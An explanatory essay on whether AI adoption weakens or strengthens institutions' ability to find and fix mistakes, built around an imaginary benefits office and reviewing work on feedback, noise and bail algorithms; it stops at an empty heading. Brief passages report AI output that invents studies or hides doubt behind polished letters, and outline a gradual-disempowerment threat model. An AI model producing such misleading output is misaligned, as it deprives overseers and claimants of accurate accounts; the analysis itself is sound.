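# Keeping institutions able to correct their mistakes when they adopt AI: feedback, situated judgement and adaptability

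## How institutions find and correct their mistakes

Institutions, such as courts, hospitals, benefit offices and insurers, are organisations that make consequential decisions, together with the rules, roles and norms they work by. All institutions make mistakes, and people can rely on them only to the extent that they find and correct those mistakes. Error correction consists of detecting a mistake, reporting it to someone with authority, changing practice, and checking that the change worked.

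Many institutions now delegate decisions to AI, meaning that an AI system makes the decision or shapes it so strongly that people rarely depart from its output. How often the system is wrong and how well the institution can correct errors are separate questions, because accuracy and correctability can move in opposite directions. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece with no measurements of its own, considers whether errors in the organisation around the system "remain visible, contestable, containable, and recoverable".

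An imaginary benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month and refuses 3,000 of them, including 300 from people who were entitled to the money. (This example ignores claims granted by mistake.) Nobody in the office knows how many refusals are wrong, because managers see only the refusals themselves and any complaints and appeals that follow. If staff find and reverse 200 of the 300 wrong refusals, 100 people are left without their money. A new system might wrongly refuse only 200 people, but in a way that made the mistakes harder to find. If only 50 of those were found and reversed, 150 people would be left without their money.

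### One wrong refusal

The office has no AI yet. Clerks decide claims using a form and a book of guidance. One of the 300 people they wrongly refuse is a cleaner whose agency pays her every four weeks, so about once a year she is paid twice in the same month. By law her entitlement depends on her average earnings, but clerks following the office's guidance add up the month's payslips. In a month with two paydays, the total is double her usual income and puts her over the limit. Suppose 40 of the 300 wrong refusals have this cause. Five things have to happen before the office has corrected this mistake.

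1. The mistake leaves a trace. Her two payslips, dated the 1st and the 29th, are in the file. Had the clerk typed in the total and thrown the slips away, nobody could later tell her case from that of a woman whose earnings really had doubled.
2. Someone recognises it. The cleaner appeals, and the appeals officer notices the dates. A more hurried officer would add up the slips again, get the same total and confirm the refusal with the evidence lying on the desk.
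3. Word reaches an authority. The appeals officer can pay the cleaner but has no power over the guidance, which belongs to the head of claims. An officer who allows the appeal and moves on to the next file has helped one person out of 40.
4. Practice changes. The head of claims rewrites the guidance so that clerks average four-weekly pay. Plenty of managers know about a fault for years and leave it alone, because the fix costs money or another department owns the form.
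5. Someone checks the change. A few months later the head of claims pulls the files of four-weekly workers to see whether the refusals have stopped. They may not have: if the claim form still has a single box for "income this month", clerks will go on filling in the total.

Any one of these five steps can fail while the other four work, and the risks of failure compound. If each step has a four-in-five chance of succeeding for a given cause of error, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three.

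In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) trace loops of this sort from Walter Shewhart's 1931 work on statistical control to the "plan, do, check, act" cycle that Japanese executives made popular. They reduce the loop to sensing, deciding and intervening. Sensing fails when information is distorted, too coarse or too late; deciding fails through paralysis or rigidity; intervening fails when the action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Five steps suit an office better than three because the person who recognises a mistake can seldom change the rule.

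### Feedback

Feedback is information about the results of decisions that reaches those who can change how decisions are made. The classic account of how much feedback a controller needs is in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. Player D (for disturbance) picks a row. Player R (for regulator) sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. R wants the same outcome every time.

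Suppose no outcome appears twice in any column. Then R can hold the outcome steady only by moving to a new column with each new row, and once R has used up the columns, the next row forces a different outcome. With *r* rows and *c* columns, at least *r*/*c* different outcomes must get through, so nine disturbances against three responses leave at least three. Written with logarithms, where V stands for variety (the number of distinguishable possibilities), the result is

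V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

This is the law of requisite variety. A controller needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. Ashby's example is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance, who needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby also concluded that a regulator can do no better than the channel that informs it allows. For example, the claim form with one income box records the same number for the cleaner's double payday and another woman's doubled wages. A clerk who sees only the form must treat them alike, and will be wrong about one of them however carefully she works.

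A controller can manage with less variety than its surroundings, although people often quote the law as saying that it must always match them. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that buffers absorb some disturbances before anyone responds to them, and that a bacterium gets by in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. An office has buffers too. If it kept paying the old rate until an appeal was over, many wrong refusals would do little harm even while nobody understood them.

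Having the information is only part of correcting a mistake. Chris Argyris of Harvard wrote that an organisation learns to the extent that it "identifies and corrects errors". *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) distinguishes two ways of doing so. A thermostat set to 68 degrees that turns the heat on when the room cools is doing single-loop learning, because it corrects the action and leaves the setting alone. If it could also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting, it would be doing double-loop learning. Paying the cleaner after her appeal is single-loop correction. To reach the other 39, the institution has to rewrite the guidance on four-weekly pay, which is double-loop correction.

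Argyris thought most organisations were bad at the double loop because of how information travels upwards. Front-line staff know their work in concrete detail. Top managers cannot absorb that detail for hundreds of people, so they rely on summaries such as counts, averages and exceptions. Staff are then held to figures that leave out the circumstances, and some protect themselves by withholding or doctoring information. Managers respond with tighter monitoring, which gives staff more reason to protect themselves. He describes a large newspaper whose executives fought one another and hoped that a clearer structure and a better financial information system would solve the problem. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the new system had made the harder ones more difficult to see. This is one case, told by a consultant who had predicted the result, so it proves little about how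 common the pattern is, but it does show that an institution can install a better information system and end up knowing less about its worst problems.

### Situated judgement

The appeals officer who noticed the payslip dates was using situated judgement, which is a decision by someone who both knows the particular case and has permission to depart from the general rule.

The term "situated judgement" owes something to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, who was studying how people used a photocopier with a computerised "expert" to help them. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, begins with two navigators. The European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, has a destination but no course, and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. Suchman argued that all action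 is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. Plans are "necessarily vague" because nobody can foresee the exact circumstances in which they will be carried out. A vague plan can still be useful. Suchman compares it to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it for herself. Office guidance can likewise leave out details, so long as the person applying it can also see the claimant's file.

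The political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge that rules leave out. His book *Seeing Like a State* makes a case for "the indispensable role of practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation" (quoted in *High modernism and expert knowledge*, 2010). We can see that such knowledge exists when workers stop using it. EconLog's *KevinDC on Jakarta Local Knowledge Rules and Marines* reprints Scott's account of Paris taxi drivers who, in disputes with the city, all began to obey every traffic regulation at once and brought the streets to a standstill.

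Scott thought official simplification could be useful. His essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes a road in Connecticut that people at one end call the Guilford Road and people at the other end call the Durham Road. Each name is useful locally, but several other towns have a Durham Road too, so an ambulance dispatcher is much better off with "Route 77". But Scott worried about what simplification leaves out. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony counted timber and revenue, then replanted the woods as rows of a single species that were easy to count. Yields were excellent for nearly a century, so the foresters' figures didn't show the mistake until the soil built up by the old forest was exhausted and growth fell steeply.

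In public offices the people with metis are front-line officials, whom Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". His account is less flattering than Scott's. According to a summary by his publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, officials are supposed to treat each case individually, but the structure of the job makes that impossible, so they fall back on rationing, screening and rubber-stamping. Lipsky also observed that such offices consistently favour some clients over others despite official rules. Discretion can therefore bring prejudice and haste into a decision as well as knowledge, and which predominates needs to be tested. Managers have their own reason to limit discretion, which is to keep control. Chin and colleagues point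 out that a delivery company that gave its drivers unlimited freedom would gain flexibility but lose some control over where the parcels go.

Situated judgement can also weaken feedback, by hiding the problems it solves. Ashby remarked that a skilled pilot's passengers cannot tell whether the air is gusty, because good regulation hides the disturbances it deals with. Suppose a kind and experienced clerk quietly averages the cleaner's pay, against the guidance. The cleaner gets her money, but the head of claims never learns that the guidance is wrong. When the clerk retires, a successor who follows the guidance starts refusing claims like hers.

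### Adaptability

Once the head of claims knows about a mistake, she still has to be able to correct it. Adaptability is the practical ability to alter, replace or withdraw a system after committing to it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that decisions about technology should protect this ability, because a technology's faults tend to show only after people have come to depend on it. Frank Schweitzer's *Resilience* (2026) discusses a related idea. It divides resilience into robustness, which is withstanding a shock, and adaptivity, "the ability to respond to change adequately", and argues that organisations which push for maximum performance often become less resilient. This is an abstract, theoretical argument from the study of complex systems, but the benefits office offers a concrete example. While clerks decide claims by hand, the head of claims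 can change practice with a memo and an afternoon's training, and can withdraw the memo a month later. If she had dismissed half the clerks to pay for software that only its supplier could modify, the same correction would need a contract negotiation.

### Handing the decision to AI

The effect of AI on the cleaner's case depends on how much of the work the office hands over. If the system only recommends, the clerk sees "refuse" beside her claim but can still open the file, see the two dates and decide against the recommendation. If the system decides, the refusal letter goes out automatically, and the appeals officer is the first person to look at her payslips, and only if she appeals. An AI agent carries out the whole task. It fetches her payroll records, works out her income, closes the claim, stops the housing payment that depended on it and drafts the reply to her appeal. Kasneci and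 Kasneci call the added danger action amplification, because a small misreading that would once have produced an incorrect sentence of text now produces a chain of changes, some hard to reverse. They would let agents take low-risk actions alone, but require a person's explicit confirmation for medium-risk actions and independent verification for the rest.

An office that uses AI only to recommend can still end up delegating the decision to it, whether or not it means to. A clerk who has ninety seconds per claim, no view of the payslips and a supervisor who frowns on overrides will confirm nearly every recommendation. Kasneci and Kasneci describe this as human oversight that remains in name after the reviewers have lost the time, evidence or authority to exercise it.

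Some argue that AI weakens an institution's ability to correct itself because it leaves less feedback, fewer experienced staff and less room to change course. Others argue that algorithms expose and correct errors that human discretion hides, since anyone with access can run a written procedure on ten thousand old cases, which is impossible with a clerk's hunch. A third view is that the technology determines little by itself, and that the outcome depends on oversight rules and the institution's design.

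## The view that AI weakens an institution's ability to correct itself

The bleakest case comes from Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University. *How AI Destroys Institutions* calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", chiefly the law, universities, the press and democratic life. They count language models, automated decision systems and predictive systems such as facial recognition as AI. They value institutions' ability to change while keeping their rules and the public's trust. The March of Dimes, an American charity, for example, set out to cure polio and turned to birth defects and premature birth after the polio vaccine succeeded. Hartzog and Silbey think AI gradually weakens this ability, so an institution becomes more rigid the more it uses AI.

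### How AI could wear an institution down

Scholars of technology use the word "affordance" for a property of an object that suggests how to use it. The shape of a coffee mug, for example, suggests lifting it to the mouth. Hartzog and Silbey think the design of AI systems encourages people to hand over tasks, skip deliberation and do without one another. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) describes their view that AI does most of its damage while working as intended. If that is right, the harm doesn't require bad intent, and a well-run benefits office that bought good software and followed the manual would still get worse at correcting itself.

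The first thing an institution loses is expertise. Once a system seems good enough to stand in for human judgement, managers under pressure to save money replace people with it. Experienced clerks leave without teaching successors, and the clerks who stay get less practice. Hartzog and Silbey argue that the institution loses whether the system is right or wrong, because somebody has to find and repair its mistakes, and when it is right the staff become "less skilled and less valued". For the loss of skill, they rely on a survey in which workers reported on their own thinking, which is weaker evidence than a test of what people can still do unaided.

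Hartzog and Silbey add that AI "can only look backwards". Suppose the benefits office trained software on its clerks' old decisions. The clerks had refused workers paid every four weeks whenever two paydays fell in one month, so the software would refuse them too. If the head of claims then rewrote the guidance, the software would keep applying the old rule until somebody retrained it. This worry applies less to a language model that reads the current guidance each time it decides a claim, because new guidance changes the result. Hartzog and Silbey treat the two kinds of system alike, although the systems differ a good deal on this point.

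Hartzog and Silbey also say that AI short-circuits decisions by cutting out the moments when people reflect on a rule or argue about it. When an insurer's software picks which medical bills to pay, the patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. The rule can be hidden from staff too. A footnote credits the legal scholar Ari Waldman with observing that AI may mainly move judgement upstream, from people who know healthcare to people who know code, rather than replace it. In the benefits office, the instruction to add up payslips used to be in a guidance book that every clerk could read and complain about. With the new software, a developer who never meets a claimant chooses between adding and averaging, perhaps without noticing that there is a choice.

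Somebody also has to object when a decision looks wrong. Hartzog and Silbey's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not passing on a computer's false report of American missiles. They write that an AI system has "no skin in the game" and so no reason to challenge a superior. Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a machine's error when a great deal depends on it, but not how often ordinary reviewers do. Another of their premises, that AI systems "rarely generate truly original, unsupported ideas", is already out of date, but their argument doesn't depend on it. An office still has a problem if nobody in it will tell the head of claims that her guidance is wrong, however inventive its software is.

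The last part of the argument, that AI isolates people, is the weakest on error correction. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", which is AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Half of the recipients came to see the sender as less capable, and 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy. The survey did not measure whether colleagues also stopped telling each other about mistakes, though they might well have. The appeals officer who notices the dates on a payslip has to tell someone, and people speak up more readily to colleagues they know and trust.

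Whether staff lose skills, managers let experienced people go and reviewers stop objecting are questions of fact. Other premises concern what institutions are for. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who receives a demand for $100,000 in back taxes, calculated by a system that nobody in the government can fully explain. They would object even if the sum were correct, because they think a state that uses force against someone owes her reasons. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who wrote that justice "is administered not on averages but in individual cases". Accuracy figures could not refute that principle, which also could not establish that the tax office would make more mistakes or find fewer of them. The two kinds of premise overlap in one respect, because a taxpayer who gets reasons can spot a false one and report it.

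Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, whom Hartzog and Silbey quote, think AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent if particular people stay accountable, staff can verify that the system works, and managers keep it out of places where it would damage the institution's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people who want to make money or get the job done fast weaken such safeguards, and that resisting the temptation would take "superhuman willpower". They also call AI a "poison pill" even "in its most optimal deployments". Their prediction about willpower is plausible for offices under pressure, but it cannot support the claim about optimal deployments, which assumes that people have kept the safeguards. One of their own footnotes also contains evidence against the prediction. When commercial legal databases offered law schools discounts in return for training students on their products,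 universities responded by building free public alternatives.

The two had once been more hopeful. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Hartzog's account of how the paper began. The two planned it as a sequel to a short piece on deepfakes, which argued that a new threat might push vulnerable institutions to the breaking point and so create an opportunity for deep repair. As they wrote, they found the threat "far more dire than we had anticipated" and decided that they had overestimated how much people wanted to safeguard institutions.

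### Errors that make other errors harder to see

Kasneci and Kasneci make the narrower claim that the most serious AI failures "degrade correction", meaning that they produce errors and also weaken the people and procedures that would have caught them.

One way AI can weaken an institution's ability to correct itself is through "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have good reason to. Each uneventful use makes people trust the system a little more. Severe failures may be too rare to reduce that trust, so people may first notice the gap when a lot is at stake.

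The benefits office could fall into this trap even if everyone read the records honestly. With the new system imagined earlier, wrong refusals fall from 300 to 200 a month, but staff find and reverse only 50, down from 200. The number of people going without money they are owed therefore rises from 100 to 150. Managers see only that reversals have fallen by three quarters, and would naturally conclude that the system is excellent and needs less checking. If they then cut the appeals staff, reversals will fall further and the system will look even better.

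Polished output makes errors harder to notice. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "uncertainty laundering" when a weakly supported output becomes a finished document that shows no sign of doubt. If the system guesses at a smudged date on a payslip, the refusal letter will still give the claimant's income to the penny, and the appeals officer has no reason to check it. The letter may also cite a real paragraph of the regulations that does not support the refusal, a problem they call "legitimacy laundering".

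Kasneci and Kasneci also worry about the longer run. AI systems increasingly learn from text and records that other AI systems wrote. Without enough fresh human data, rare cases, such as a cleaner with two paydays in one month, can disappear from what the systems learn. They say that some of this evidence is new, and they treat it as an early warning.

They propose that before anyone counts faster processing as progress, safety reviews should ask whether a system "improves or degrades" the institution's capacity to correct errors, and they list indicators to watch. Unlike Hartzog and Silbey's wording, theirs allows for an AI system that improves this capacity.

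### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason based more on power than on knowledge. People control states and economies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems also serve people because they need people to run. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs workers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. As AI takes over the work, that leverage shrinks. A state that drew most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. People's loss of influence in one area would then lead to losses in another, because economic power buys political influence and governments set the rules of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible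 without any sudden seizure of power.

Clerks in the benefits office have some of this leverage. If they think a rule is cruel, they can complain, work slowly, talk to a journalist or resign, and the head of claims has to take some notice because she cannot pay claims without them. If AI agents did the work, she could keep the rule for as long as she liked.

This argument holds even if the AI makes no mistakes, and it gets stronger as the systems improve, because better systems make staff easier to do without. But the leverage it describes has always been uneven. The office never needed the cleaner's labour, and her protection comes mostly from the law, the courts and other people's votes. Officials have also cooperated with many bad rules. Kulveit and colleagues' theory is about whole societies, whereas a single office could still answer to a minister and a judge after its clerks lost their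 leverage.

### Worse than what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract of his reply, which centres on the question "relative to what?" Perlman thinks Hartzog and Silbey are comparing institutions that use AI with ideal institutions, in which courts are always accountable and universities are devoted to free inquiry, rather than with real ones. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman wants them to consider how fragile institutions have been and where AI might help.

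Any judgement about AI and errors depends heavily on what AI is compared with. The benefits office leaves 100 people a month without their money before it buys any software, and the newspaper that Argyris studied hid its worst problems from itself without any AI. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, quotes Perlman's example of someone who cannot get a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect AI help is "no assistance at all". The cleaner may be in the same position. If a chatbot tells her that the law goes by average earnings, she may appeal where she would otherwise have given up, and the office would then learn of a mistake it would have missed. Hartzog and Silbey accept that generative AI can help people "churn out grievances", but they think resolving them takes people working together.

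They also answer Perlman, in effect, in a footnote to their original draft, where they write that taking AI out of institutions would not necessarily fix them, but adding it will weaken them. So they are comparing institutions that use AI with today's flawed institutions without it. That comparison is fair, but they do not carry it out. For example, they mention that the US Food and Drug Administration uses an AI assistant called Elsa, which has reportedly invented studies. To know whether the agency now makes more mistakes, or catches fewer, we would also need to know how its reviewers did before Elsa.

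Hartzog and Silbey have not softened their verdict in response to Perlman's objection, and the abstract they revised in June 2026 still contains the words "death sentence". Their remedies are milder than that phrase suggests. They want outright bans on some practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, along with local action and work on inequality. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses this mismatch and the case for AI tools built for a particular institution. Anyone who accepts that case can no longer claim that AI as such is the problem.

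Horwitz finds the question about baselines "somewhat beside the point", and admires Hartzog and Silbey for treating institutions as social processes with a value beyond their output. But he suspects the decline began before AI. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* criticised the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in to them. In Horwitz's view, that already showed the disregard for hierarchy and roles that Hartzog and Silbey blame on AI. He suggests that AI may be an accelerant on "a house that's already on fire". If so, an institution's decline after adopting AI is weak evidence that AI caused it, unless similar institutions without AI are holding up better.

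Horwitz also notes that the two sides weigh risk differently. Perlman wants ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as arguing for precaution because the damage would be catastrophic and permanent. Which approach makes sense depends partly on whether an institution can reverse its decision. If the benefits office can drop its software next month, a trial carries little risk and would supply the comparison Perlman asks for. If it has already dismissed the clerks who knew the work, it may be unable to drop the software even after finding that it was a mistake.

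### What would have to be observed

If this view is right, institutions that adopt AI should differ measurably from similar institutions that do not, or from how they were before adopting it.

1. A smaller share of wrong decisions comes to light, even if there are fewer wrong decisions in all. The benefits office could find out with a random audit, which is a full re-examination of decisions chosen by chance. In the example, the share falls from two thirds to a quarter.
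2. Reviewers catch fewer mistakes in AI output than in a colleague's work, and they catch fewer still after a long run of good results.
3. Staff who have worked with AI do worse when they have to decide cases without it, and new staff never become as good as the people they replaced.
4. Managers who know about a fault take longer to fix it, because they depend on a supplier or no longer employ anyone who understands the work.
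5. Institutions with fewer human staff respond less to complaints and objections, even when their decisions are just as accurate. This is the prediction that follows from *Gradual Disempowerment*.
6. All this happens in well-run institutions as well as careless ones. Hartzog and Silbey need this more than anything else on the list, because they say the harm comes from the design of AI. If it turned up only where managers had cut corners, the blame would belong to the managers.

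If one institution adopted AI and then found and fixed a larger share of its mistakes, that would show the harm is not inevitable, though it would take many such cases to show that the harm is unusual.

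## The view that algorithms expose and correct errors that human discretion hides

The opposite view starts from Perlman's question, "relative to what?" Its supporters think that officials make a great many mistakes, and that most of these mistakes stay hidden because one person decides each case, once, and nobody sees what a colleague would have decided.

### Noise

In their book *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguish noise from bias. Bias pushes decisions in one direction, as when an office refuses too many claims from the self-employed. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on cases that deserve the same treatment. For example, one clerk might grant a claim that another would have refused, so the result depends on which clerk handles it.

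An institution can measure noise by having several people judge the same cases separately. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit in which two of the three authors had underwriters at an insurance company set prices for the same policies. In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman defines the measure as the difference between two people's figures divided by their average. The median difference between underwriters was 55%, which is the difference between prices of $725 and $1,275 for the same policy. For the staff who decided how much to pay on claims, it was 43%. When the three authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book, mentions a study that also found noise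 in criminal courts, where the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half.

A noise audit can show that some decisions must be wrong, but not which ones. Suppose the head of claims gives the cleaner's file to 20 clerks, and 14 refuse the claim while six grant it. If she asks the six for their reasons, they will tell her that they average four-weekly pay, contrary to the guidance, and she will discover a fault that their kindness had hidden.

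She can do this without AI if she has some staff time and is willing to look. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that many organisations have information about their noise but "don't want to look at it", because it makes people look bad and they don't know what to do about it.

### Testing and repairing a model

Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025) summarises Sunstein's case that algorithms can avoid both bias and noise. Software can be consistently wrong, so consistency alone is a weak reason to use it. The claim that its errors are easier to find and fix is more interesting.

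Suppose the office buys software that adds up each month's payslips, as the clerks did. A tester takes the cleaner's claim, moves her second payday from the 29th to the 1st of the next month, and runs the claim again. This time the software grants it. The cleaner's average earnings are the same, so the decision must depend on something that shouldn't matter. The tester can repeat this for every four-weekly worker in last year's files and count how many decisions change. She couldn't test a clerk this way, because he would remember the first version of the claim, and the reason he gave for refusing it might not be the real one.

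The error is also quicker to fix in software. A developer changes the calculation once, and the software then averages everyone's pay. An institution with a thousand clerks has to retrain them one by one, and some will keep adding up payslips out of habit.

Algorithms might also help find people's mistakes. In *Machines Finding Injustice*, Laqueur and Copus propose training a model to predict how a court usually decides, then having people review the decisions that depart most from its predictions. This would catch a careless or moody judge, but not the mistake in the cleaner's case. Most clerks refuse claims like hers, so the model would predict a refusal and flag the decisions to pay. A reviewer who asked those clerks why they paid might find the fault in the guidance, but one who trusted the majority would wrongly correct the clerks who paid.

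Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, applied a similar method to 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted many small decision trees, which are flow charts of simple questions, to each magistrate's rulings. About 18% of rulings matched none of the trees that fitted that magistrate well. They read 100 of these rulings and traced every one to an error on a form, a record from another county, or a detail that the magistrate knew but the data left out, such as how violent an assault had been. The method therefore exposed faults in the court's records, which the court can fix, but some rulings that looked like errors were situated judgements.

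Manchanda and colleagues also found that a magistrate gave similar cases the same outcome 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The researchers had already removed the rulings that fitted no tree, which probably makes each magistrate look more consistent than they really are. Some of the disagreements followed a clear pattern. The trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite outcomes in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger, which would be hard to notice by reading one ruling at a time.

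How easily a tester can count errors depends on the kind of software. A fixed formula gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, but generative AI can answer one question correctly and a nearly identical one wrongly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows mathematically why average scores can then mislead. One of its examples is a bridge that alternates between two-metre spans and more dangerous eight-metre spans. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In the same way, users can meet a system's weak spots more often than its average score suggests. If the benefits office used a language model to read claims, the tester would have to think of the two-payday case, try it in many wordings, and try them all again after each repair.

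### The bail study

The best-known evidence for this view is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Bail decisions suited a test of prediction because the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be arrested again, not, for example, what punishment the defendant deserved. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the study and later work.

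Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict that risk from defendants' records, measuring "crime" mainly as failure to appear in court. Their main difficulty was selective labels, meaning that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Because the courts assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, the researchers could use the behaviour of defendants released by lenient judges to get some idea of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

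They then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. If the number of people in jail stayed the same, crime fell by up to 24.7%. If crime stayed the same, the number in jail fell by up to 41.9%.

The model also showed where the judges went wrong. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it learned their usual habits without their day-to-day variation.

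All this was a simulation, and later research has narrowed the conclusion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Results improved when an algorithm took over the decisions where those mistakes occurred, but whether they improved when it took over every decision depended on how one weighs the harm of crime against the harm of jail.

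*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history. In the interim results, seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. In Utah, the same instrument was more lenient than the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 53% of the cases decided without the score, the judge required cash bail although the score favoured release.

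Kleinberg and colleagues' model was much more flexible than a simple points system, and neither trial tested a model like it. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The bail research is therefore good evidence that an algorithm can expose human errors, but much weaker evidence that a court with the algorithm will correct them.

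### Human judgement as a flawed algorithm

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, respond to the common criticism that algorithms are biased and impossible to understand. They argue that governments already run on algorithms that are harder to inspect, namely human brains and the procedures people use to make group decisions. Fatigue, poor memory and racial prejudice distort individual judgement, and groupthink distorts committee decisions. Coglianese and Lai therefore think officials should compare the two kinds of algorithm for each task and adopt the digital kind only where it would demonstrably improve on what they have.

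Algorithms should be compared with human judgement, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The volunteers were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use, so the software seemed to add very little. But the volunteers were told straight away whether each answer was right, feedback that judges rarely get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that people did considerably worse in later experiments without it.

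Many institutions will keep their staff and give them software, so the comparison should also include staff using software. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that such combinations have problems of their own. Solove and Matsumi (2024) worry that when people and machines decide together, attention shifts from the moral questions to whatever the machine handles.

### Predicting a convenient substitute

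A tester can count a model's errors only against the outcomes recorded in its data, and these may be a poor substitute for what the institution cares about. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but many crimes never reach the police, and the number of arrests depends partly on police resources. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes models trained on convictions, which require stronger evidence than arrests. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out crimes that went undetected or never led to a conviction.

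The benefits office would have the same problem, because its files don't record who was entitled to money. If a developer treated every refusal without a successful appeal as correct, people who gave up would count as rightly refused. The software could then score well by refusing the people least likely to appeal.

Imai and colleagues describe a further problem that would remain even if crime records were perfect. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge releases him without cash bail, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, and some would be arrested again either way. Bail would prevent a new arrest for some and cause one for others. Two people can have the same high score even though bail would prevent a new arrest for only one of them.

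Supporters of algorithms can reply that a developer has to choose a target and write it down, so other people can argue with it, whereas a judge may never state her aims. Imai and colleagues, for example, varied how much weight they gave to cash bail, new crimes and needless detention, and showed that these choices could change which way of deciding came out best. But they had unusually good access, including to the paper files that the Utah judges had used. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about how the tool works, which makes its choices much harder to dispute.

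### The same mistake everywhere

Human mistakes can at least vary from person to person. Suppose 60 workers who are paid every four weeks claim benefits in a month when they have two paydays. Clerks refuse 40 of them and approve the other 20, who happen to get a clerk who averages their pay. Software that copied the majority would refuse all 60. It would also remove the disagreement between clerks that a noise audit could have detected.

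One reply is that scattered mistakes don't cancel out, because paying one worker doesn't help another whom the office wrongly refused. Human mistakes are also less scattered than they look, because all 40 refusals come from the same book of guidance, which already works much like a shared algorithm. Sixty identical mistakes should also be easier to recognise than sixty different ones, and a single repair would stop them all.

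Whether the software does more harm therefore depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. If the office finds it after two months, 120 people have missed out. The clerks' mistake affects 40 people a month, so it would do as much harm in three months, and it might go on for years. But if nobody notices the fault in the software either, it harms 60 people a month, compared with the clerks' 40.

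*Competing Algorithms for Law* suggests a way to find such faults sooner. An institution would put some untested data in a "lockbox", and people who objected to its algorithm could offer rivals to be compared with it on that data. This might work well if the lockbox held the right answers. If it held the clerks' old decisions, a rival that averaged the cleaner's pay would be marked down even though it was right. Rival models may also make the same mistakes as each other.

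### Evidence that would support this view

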